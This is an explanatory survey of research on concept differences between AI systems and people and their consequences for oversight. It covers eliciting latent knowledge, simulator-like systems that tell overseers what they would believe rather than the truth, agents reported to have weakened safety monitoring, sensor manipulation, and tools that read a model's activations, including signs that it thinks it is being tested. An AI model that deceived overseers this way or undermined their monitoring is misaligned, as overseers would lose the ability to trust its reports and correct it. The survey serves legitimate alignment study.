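Suppose the file-clearing assistant describes files only by when someone last opened them. An expert tells it that it should have kept one stale file, and later that it should have deleted another. The two files look the same to the assistant, so no rule it can state would satisfy both remarks. It can infer that its description lacks something and ask how the files differed, rather than averaging the remarks or treating one as a mistake. The expert replies that somebody needed the first file. The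 assistant then adds to its model whether somebody needs a file, and works out what depends on that. A remark can also name an unfamiliar action, which the assistant can add to its options.

Innes and Lascarides proved that their program converges on optimal behaviour even if it starts unaware of things that are critical to success, and in their experiments it did so on both small and large problems. It learned faster when it kept what it had already worked out than when it started again after each discovery, which is a practical argument for something like Karni and Vierø's rule.

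The researchers could check success directly because they had built the decision problems and knew the best behaviour in each. The guarantee depends on an expert who has the right concept and can put it into words. The file assistant would also need a way to tell which files are needed, which the word "need" alone wouldn't provide.

### Repairing a misunderstanding in conversation

Outside such experiments, people often can't say which concept is missing. If the person who wanted a poster for a five-year-old replies "make it less childish", the system may mute the colours, which were fine, and keep all the text.

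Subramonyam and colleagues propose that people and systems should correct the interpretation behind a result as well as the result itself. They describe an interpretation as a frame that lists the attributes that matter for the task, the value each should take, how they depend on one another, what is permissible, and which of them have priority. (This is broader than a frame in Charness and Sontuoso's experiments.) The poster system might show that it is thinking about colour, lettering and imagery, and aiming for bright, rounded and cartoon-like. The requester can then respond with a specific repair:

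| What differs | A possible repair for the poster |
|---|---|
| An attribute is missing | Point out that the amount of text matters too |
| The same word has different values | Explain that "playful" doesn't mean visually busy |
| The priorities differ | Put readability ahead of novelty |
| The whole framing differs | Ask for a children's museum poster, not a birthday invitation |

Subramonyam and colleagues call such interventions alignment moves, and a structured sequence of them an alignment game. Moves can change the situation, the reasoning that produces a frame, or the frame itself. For example, asking the system to imagine a child who sees the poster from across a hallway might lead it to account for legibility without any mention of text. The two sides need to agree only as far as the task requires.

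Subramonyam and colleagues developed the framework over more than 200 hours of discussion, comparing their categories with breakdowns reported for earlier systems. It offers a vocabulary for repairs, with examples from teaching materials, creative coding and essay writing, but no data on whether people who use the moves get better or faster results. The researchers don't assume that the frame a system displays reflects its internal workings. Someone requesting posters could therefore correct every line of the display and still get cartoons, so testing the framework would require checking the posters.

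### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

In these repairs, the person has a concept that the machine lacks. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Oxford studied the reverse case. They searched AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, for concepts that human players lacked, and then tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

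They represented each concept as a list of numbers v that picks out a pattern in the network's internal activity. To find one, they compared a line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines it had considered, and solved

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the network's activity at step t of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is its activity at the same step of a worse one. The condition requires the pattern to be at least as strong in the preferred line as in the worse one at every step. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, keeps the concept simple. For plans that avoid something, the researchers reversed the inequality.

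The researchers had many candidate concepts, so they filtered them for teachability and then for novelty. To test whether a concept was teachable, they took an early version of AlphaZero that seldom agreed with the final one about positions involving the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. They kept the concept only if the early version improved more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. To pass the novelty test, a concept had to be one they could reconstruct more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games. The teachability test removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the novelty test removed 27.1% of the rest.

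Each grandmaster then worked on a different set of three or four concepts. They solved four puzzles per concept, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or explained the concepts to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
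| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

(The published table gives the last score as 7 of 15, but the gain of 6 percentage points beside it fits 7 of 16, as does the 44% in the preprint by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023).)

One puzzle shows what the grandmasters had to learn. The grandmaster given this puzzle moved White's bishop directly to e3. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, so that a black pawn advances to h6 to attack it, and then retreats to e3. The pawn's advance leaves Black's king exposed, and in one continuation White can successfully sacrifice the queen for a bishop and a knight. Without the pawn on h6, the same sacrifice would lose. Strong players knew the individual ideas, but were not used to combining them in such a position. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for the concept before the lesson and two of four after it. The researchers found it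 hard to say exactly what the puzzles for this concept had in common.

Scores improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But for those changes to total 11 extra correct answers, the ordinary standard error across concepts must be at least 0.3, so the improvement is less certain than reported.

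A bigger problem is that no grandmaster studied unrelated AlphaZero positions for comparison, although the researchers had used this control when they trained the early version of the program. The grandmasters may therefore have learned to look for strange moves in general. The researchers think this is less likely for players who routinely search for such moves, and they present the study as a proof of concept. It shows that people may be able to learn concepts from examples before anyone can describe them, which is encouraging if machine concepts have no ready translation into human terms.

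Concepts in a network's deeper layers may be harder to connect with human ones. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in deeper layers.

### New words for machine concepts

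Grandmasters can learn from a handful of positions because they already know so much chess. For other subjects, people and machines may need new words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* for coining words both to teach machines human concepts and to give people names for machine concepts. They suggest that a useful word should be general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative.

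*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) tested a way to add words to a language model. The model represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The researchers added a new word and adjusted only its embedding. In training, they added a request such as "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the blank, to ordinary questions, and paired each question with an answer that showed the intended quality, such as flattery or brevity. The model learned what the word meant only from these answers.

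In one experiment, researchers trained words for seven simple qualities in Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model, using 2,100 examples for each word, and tested them on 100 new questions. Each word's score was the share of the difference between the model's usual answers and the training answers that the word reproduced. The average score was 92%. Six of the words scored 95% or more, but the word for long answers scored only 36%.

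The researchers then asked the model what its new words meant, although it had never seen a definition. When they asked for synonyms of the new word for one-sentence answers, one reply was "lack". A person relying on the dictionary would have rejected this translation, but asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also worked on a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median fell from 37 to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such a word a machine-only synonym.

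The researchers found this out through "plug-in evaluation", which replaces the new word with the model's description of it and checks whether the answers change in the same way. The check is necessary because they wrote the opening of the model's reply themselves, for example "Ok, here's a list of 5 synonyms", so the model was bound to offer something. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) uses similar openings. Single synonyms did poorly, with the first one suggested averaging 25%. Longer descriptions, which Gemini compiled from the model's replies to a questionnaire, reached 83%.

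A high score doesn't prove that a description is accurate. The description for deliberately wrong answers scored 127%, more than the training answers themselves, but it included instructions to reply with random words or strings of characters. Such replies are wrong, but useless to someone who wants plausible wrong answers for a quiz. Gemini may also have imitated the style of some questionnaire replies instead of summarising what they said. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened with the word for frequent use of "like", whose description scored only 32%.

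The researchers used most of these words to teach the model concepts that people had chosen. One word was closer to a machine concept. It meant answers to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer, a quality that people have no obvious way to recognise. Gemma succeeded 67% of the time with the new word, compared with 28% with five examples in the prompt instead. For short answers, the examples worked better, at 92% compared with 74% for the new word. A new word seems most useful when the concept is hard to convey otherwise.

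*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) uses new words for a different purpose. Inoculation prompting is a way to train a model on data with an unwanted trait, such as flattery, without making the trait a habit. The training prompt asks for the trait, so the model learns to show it only on request, and the prompt is left out when people use the model. The new method first trains a word for the trait, then uses that word as the entire prompt. Because earlier work had found that meaningless prompts offered little protection, the researchers train the model to answer questions about the trait as well as obey requests for it. They also train it to produce the word, not just read it, and compare the trained word with a control word made of random numbers. This comparison can show whether the protection comes from what the word means to the model or only from the word being unfamiliar.

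## Overseeing an AI system whose concepts differ from ours

The researchers who taught Gemma new words could check its answers, but an overseer (the person or body that judges, approves or corrects what an AI system does) often has to ask about things that nobody can easily check. Suppose a firm uses an AI system to look after its backups. The manager relies on a status screen that shows green when a backup is complete and red when it isn't. The system also reads the disk logs, which show that the screen occasionally freezes on green. The manager asks, "Are the tax records backed up?"

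### Two ways to answer a question

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described the general problem in terms of two state spaces. The person explains what they observe with states from a set S, and the AI system explains the same observations with states from a different set, S′. Questions in ordinary language have a clear meaning only for the states in S. A system could learn to answer them as a translator or as a simulator:

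- A translator works out what is going on in its own terms, converts the result into the person's terms with a map c from S′ to S, and answers from that.
- A simulator takes what the person would observe, works out which state in S the person would infer from it, and gives the answer the person would reach.

In the backup example, they differ in only one case:

| Backup | Status screen | Translator's answer | Simulator's answer |
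|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Green | Yes | Yes |
| Missing | Red | No | No |
| Missing | Frozen on green | No | Yes |

Both systems answer every question correctly in cases like the first two rows, so feedback on those cases alone can't distinguish between them. The manager could check more thoroughly by restoring a file from the backup. But a simulator could then learn to predict what the manager concludes after restoring the file. It would still differ from a translator wherever that check fails, for example if the restored file is an out-of-date copy with the right name.

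Feedback on cases the manager misjudges is worse than no feedback. If the screen is frozen in 1% of training cases and the manager marks "yes" as correct in each of those cases, the simulator scores 100% and the translator 99%.

### An impossibility theorem that assumes shared concepts

In 2021 Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu gave the name "eliciting latent knowledge" to the problem of training a capable system to report honestly what it believes, including about variables hidden from the people asking. Friedl, Ward and colleagues define the problem formally in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) and prove that a broad class of training methods can't guarantee success.

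In their definitions, an answer is honest if it gives the value that the system itself considers most likely. It can still be false, as when a football referee trusts a linesman who has made a mistake. A system is robustly capable if it does as well as possible under every shift in conditions. The theorem has three main assumptions:

1. The training reward depends on whether an answer matches the evaluator's best guess.
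2. The evaluator is always right in training, but would be wrong in some situation that training doesn't include.
3. Training is indifferent between systems that are robustly capable in the training conditions, so it may produce any of them.

Under these assumptions, training may produce a simulator instead of an honest system. Because the evaluator's best guess is always true in training, a system that reports the truth and a system that reports the evaluator's opinion both earn the highest possible reward, as the table shows.

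Friedl and colleagues give the example of a system that learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the system could learn to predict either correctness or the engineer's verdict, which differ when code has flaws too subtle for the engineer to find. A second theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes during training. If the pattern behind the mistakes is learnable, then under some technical conditions every robustly capable system is a simulator.

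The main theorem shows only that a simulator may result, not that one probably will, and it depends mostly on its third assumption. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, and the theorem wouldn't apply to a method that happened to favour honest ones. But someone would have to show that a method did so, and the system's behaviour in training couldn't provide the evidence.

None of this depends on a difference in concepts. Friedl and colleagues assume that the system's model of the world has the same variables as the true one, that the developers and the system agree on those variables, and that every question clearly refers to one of them. The manager and the backup system could have the same concept of a complete backup and still have this problem. If their concepts differed, it might also be unclear what honesty required. Friedl and colleagues ask what it would mean to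 answer honestly about a variable that has no counterpart in the system's model, but leave the question open.

The auctions described earlier don't solve this problem either. They make honesty profitable by tying each bidder's contract or payment to the bids. A deployed AI system usually receives no reward for a particular answer, so its training has to produce honesty that persists without one.

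### What an overseer may conclude from a true report

Even if training has succeeded and every report the AI makes is true, a difference in concepts limits what the overseer can conclude. Guerdjikova and colleagues don't apply their theory of translation to AI oversight, but their definitions imply a rule for it.

The overseer can conclude from a true report only its outer translation (the most specific statement in the overseer's language that the report implies) and whatever follows from that translation. If the outer translation implies that an action is safe, a true report justifies approving it. Otherwise, the report alone doesn't rule out that the action is unsafe.

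In the oil trading example, the yuan speaker could be a purchasing program and the dollar speaker its supervisor. The program reports a price between 500 and 700 yuan, and the outer translation of this report is "between 70 and 110 dollars". A supervisor whose limit is 110 dollars can approve the purchase, but one whose limit is 100 dollars can't, because the price could be 103 dollars (about 687 yuan). The inner translation, "between 80 and 100 dollars", would have made the purchase look safe to the second supervisor.

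The program could run the same check in its own language. By the first axiom of translation, the outer translation of a report implies "safe" exactly when the report implies the inner translation of "safe". With a limit of 100 dollars, the inner translation of "safe" is "between 0 and 600 yuan", which a report of 500 to 700 yuan doesn't imply.

When one side's concepts leave out a possibility, it matters which side runs the check. If the program allows for negative prices and the supervisor doesn't, a report of "below 200 yuan" has no outer translation, so the supervisor can't safely conclude anything from it. But the supervisor would take it to mean "below 30 dollars" and approve. At a negative price, the seller pays someone to take the oil away, and the firm may have nowhere to put it. The program could detect the gap because "below 200 yuan" doesn't imply "between 0 and 600 yuan", so the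 safeguard depends on the system the supervisor is supposed to oversee.

The rule can also be too strict. The outer translation of "this file is stale" is "this file is either needed or not needed", so a person who followed the rule would never approve deleting a file based on that report alone. This is the right decision for the file-clearing assistant, since deleting all 50 stale files gave a payoff of −60. But if losing a needed file reduced the payoff by only 2 instead of 10, deleting them would give a payoff of 40 − 20 = 20, and the rule would still forbid it. The rule suits actions whose worst outcome is unacceptable. For other actions, the overseer needs to know how likely each outcome is.

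An AI agent may also interpret an instruction as permitting more than the person intended. In October 2026, OpenAI described agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. OpenAI had no satisfying explanation, and the cause remains unsettled.

### Modelling what the overseer believes

Feedback from a mistaken overseer can still be useful to a system that accounts for the mistake. In a 2017 experiment, people watched video of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball, and some gave it good marks when it was only in front of the ball. Those marks were still good evidence that people wanted the hand to grasp the ball, even though they were unreliable evidence of what it had done.

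In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Leon Lang and Patrick Forré turn this idea into a method. They describe a person's ontology as a list of features, each of which the person likes or dislikes to some degree. If ε_i is how strongly the person believes feature i is present and r_i is how much they value it, their rating is

rating = Σ ε_i r_i

The true value of what the system did has the same form, with the actual strengths λ_i replacing the believed ones. A system that knows both sets of strengths can find the values r_i from the ratings, then judge its behaviour by what really happened.

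In one example, a person judges code by four features: security flaws, syntax errors, simplicity and whether it works. The person rates four samples, one of which works but contains a security flaw that the person doesn't notice. Since the person never believes that a security flaw is present, the ratings contain no information about how much the person dislikes such flaws. A system could fit the ratings perfectly and still model the person as liking them.

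Adding a sample in which the person notices a flaw solves the problem. Suppose the person gives 4 to the sample with the unnoticed flaw and −6 to an otherwise identical sample with a flaw they notice. A system with information about what the person noticed infers that a flaw is worth −10, so the first sample should also be rated −6. If a system instead treats both flaws as noticed, the two samples look identical but have different ratings. Treating that difference as random error gives a best fit in which a flaw is worth only −5.

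This works only if the person sometimes recognises each kind of problem. Ratings cannot show how much people would object to a danger that no evaluator has ever thought of. Similarly, buyers who had never thought about motors could not infer anything from a seller's silence about them.

Nobody can write down all the features a person uses, but Lang and Forré show that an exact list isn't necessary. A larger set of features can replace it if, for each of the person's features, some fixed weighted sum of the larger set gives both its actual value and the value the person believes it has. The ratings must also leave no ambiguity in the larger model. They suggest using the internal activations of a capable AI model as the larger set, partly because earlier studies found that such models represent many human concepts as weighted sums of this kind.

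The difficult part is making the model misunderstand things the way the person does. Lang and Forré suggest prompting it to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal and report no experiments. A prompt might change what the model writes without changing its internal representations. The method would then overestimate what the person knows.

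### A better-informed person whom the system asks less

Giving the overseer more information seems a more direct remedy. In the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, an AI assistant can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a person to allow or stop the action. The person and the assistant want the same outcome. If the person is rational and knows everything the assistant knows, the assistant loses nothing by waiting. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when each player knows something the other doesn't.

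In one of their examples, an assistant has written code to delete some files. The person's operating system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is of type A or B, with all six combinations equally likely. Only the assistant sees the type of code. The table shows the payoff to both players from running it, and not running it is worth 0:

| Version | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
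| 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose the person knows only whether the version number starts with 1 or 2. The best plan is for the assistant to always ask and for the person to agree only on version 2.0. This gives an average payoff of (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

Now suppose the person learns the full version number. If the assistant kept asking every time, the person would agree on versions 1.1 and 2.0, for an average of (−2 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6 = 7/6. They can do better if the assistant runs type A code without asking and asks only about type B, which halves the number of requests. The person can then infer from a request that the code is type B, so they refuse only on version 1.0, where running it would yield −5. The average rises to (1 − 2 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6 = 4/3.

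The assistant asks less because its choice to ask also serves as a message about the code. If it could name the type, it could ask every time and the average would be 10/6. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant that can communicate everything it observes has an optimal plan in which it always defers. They also show that giving it a slightly larger but still limited set of messages can make it defer less.

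Both players in this example understand what types A and B are. If the person lacked those categories, naming the type wouldn't help. The difference in concepts would then work much like a limit on messages, even if the messages could be any length.

Garber and colleagues argue that the assistant's plan can be a concern even though it gives the person the best possible average payoff. The payoff in such a model may not represent everything people want, because most ways of writing down payoffs can't express some complex preferences. They leave open whether examples like this are common in practice, and they assume that asking carries no penalty. If asking took time, the assistant would have a more ordinary reason to ask less.

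### Goals in concepts that the system later replaces

A system that improves its model of the world may replace the concepts its designers used to define its goal. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) gives the example of an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model that contains no clearly defined atoms, its goal no longer determines which states are good.

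Designers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, since the possible readings stay the same when its model of the world changes. De Blanc rejects this because people care about the world, not the sensors, and the agent might learn to manipulate the sensors.

De Blanc instead proposes translating the goal. If U assigns a value to each old state and φ maps each new state to old ones, possibly with probabilities, the agent can value a new state by applying φ and then U. To find φ, de Blanc also looks for a map from old states to new ones, and chooses the pair of maps that makes each model's translated predictions match the other's as closely as possible.

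In a small test, an agent models a corridor as having four positions, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that there are five positions. The best map from ten runs sends the new ends to the old ends, the new second position to the old second, the new fourth to the old third, and the new middle to the old second or third with a probability of about one half each. The agent's goal is therefore still to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect. If its goal had been the old third position, the same map would have given the new fourth position full value and the new middle about half, which is less obviously right.

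De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says that it takes too much computation for large models. A map can also preserve predictions without preserving what mattered. Suppose an assistant has to keep the tax records and discovers that a "file" is a series of saved versions. Mapping the old file to the latest version, or to the whole series, gives the same predictions about what people see when they open it. Only mapping it to the whole series keeps the earlier drafts that an auditor might want.

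John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* applies the same concern to human values. An AI system might try to learn what someone wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking for a ranking. If one world contains a genocide in a remote country that the pictures don't reveal, the person will rank it about the same as a world with no genocide, even though they would much prefer the latter. The person's values concern latent variables in their own model of the world, so the system has to find their counterparts in its own model, and these may not exist.

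### Putting a network's internals into words

The impossibility theorem concerns training that depends only on a system's behaviour, so tools that read its internals might do better. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes such a tool from the AI company Anthropic. Its two parts both start as copies of the language model under study. A verbalizer turns one of the model's activations into a description in English, and a reconstructor uses only that description to produce an approximation of the original activation. The pair is trained to make the approximation as close as possible. On a scale where 0 means no better than guessing the average activation and 1 means a perfect copy, the reconstructions scored 0.6 to 0.8.

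Nothing in this training forces a description to be true, or even readable, so the researchers checked the descriptions in other ways:

- **Editing them.** Descriptions suggested that the model Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in a description to a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the model's activations, and got a different rhyme about half the time.
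- **Looking for outside evidence.** An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Descriptions suggested that it took the user for a native Russian speaker. The researchers then found training examples in which the prompt was in English but the answer was still in the original foreign language.
- **Changing the circumstances.** Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is in a test. But descriptions mentioned tests more often in evaluations than in ordinary use, and less often when the researchers made the evaluations more realistic.

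The descriptions also made false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred over several neighbouring words were more reliable than isolated ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues established this only for claims about the model's input text. They had no similar way to score claims about the model's reasoning, which are the claims an overseer most needs.

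Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that successfully reconstructing an activation from a description shows only that the description contains enough information to identify it, just as "the man with the champagne" can pick out the right guest at a party even if his glass contains water. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence from a similar tool for this distinction between identifying and explaining. The tool's descriptions were enough to pick the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet simple classifiers working directly on the activations were better at sorting them into categories.

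In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested how useful the descriptions are by prompting Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to identify the age of a blog's author, the period of a book, or the native language of someone writing in English. For almost every phrasing of the question, the model answered more accurately when it was given descriptions of its own activations than when it was given the text. The descriptions therefore brought out information that the model contained but couldn't report when asked directly, a modest success at eliciting latent knowledge.

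Other tests went less well. In one, the researchers showed the model 30 multiple-choice questions with a mark beside the right answer, then one with the mark beside a wrong answer. They tested whether the descriptions showed if the mark had caused a mistake. Scores stopped improving after the first 100 rounds of training, and none of their changes to the method raised them. The researchers cite another study in which several tools for reading activations, including this one, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour.

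On two tests, including the one about historical periods, scores fell after the early rounds even though reconstruction kept improving. This is direct evidence that a better reconstruction score doesn't always mean a more useful description.

Bazzani and Mossing also tried rewarding true claims, with a language model judging the descriptions. After 50 further rounds of this training, many more of the checkable claims were accurate, but longer training made the claims vague. The judge could reward or penalise only claims it could verify, so this training has the same weakness as the manager's feedback on backups. A verbalizer could learn to be accurate about the text while still inventing claims about the model's reasoning.

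*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim in a description separately, by whether it is true of the activation and grounded in it. This is stricter than scoring the whole description by reconstruction, but the paper does not treat a passing claim as an account of what the model goes on to compute. An activation could contain the information that a file is needed without that information affecting whether the assistant deletes it.

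An overseer can't learn much from what a description leaves out. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies models that answer questions about another model's activations. It distinguishes whether a concept is present in an activation from whether the answering model can put it into words, and finds that some answering models can't describe particular concepts even when they are present.

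### Would shared concepts be enough?

Some researchers expect AI systems to form most of the concepts that people have. The theory of natural latents supports this view, and so does the simple form in which models seem to represent many human concepts. If these researchers are right, outer translations will usually be close to the original reports, and an overseer will lose little by relying on the translations.

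Shared concepts might also make a translator easier to train. A translator needs its own model of the world and the map c, while a simulator needs its own model and the person's. Christiano's concern was that c might be more complicated than the person's model, in which case training that favours simple solutions would tend to produce simulators. He wasn't confident in this argument, and it is weakest if the system already has the person's concepts, because c is then short while a simulator still has to represent the person's mistakes. The third assumption of the impossibility theorem would then fail, because training would tend to favour translators over simulators.

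How much this helps depends on what else the system has learned. A language model that already predicts people well has most of what it needs to simulate the overseer, so the simulation may add very little complexity.

Christiano has also suggested that a difference in concepts may not be a fundamental problem, because events that people can't understand matter to them only through consequences that they can understand. Suppose an AI system's plan involves tiny machines for which people have no concept, and the machines would slowly bias people's decisions. A system that foresees this could warn people about the bias without describing the machines, and people could reject the plan without learning new physics. But only a translator would give that warning. A simulator would report what people would conclude from their own observations, and the machines might have tampered with the cameras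 people rely on.
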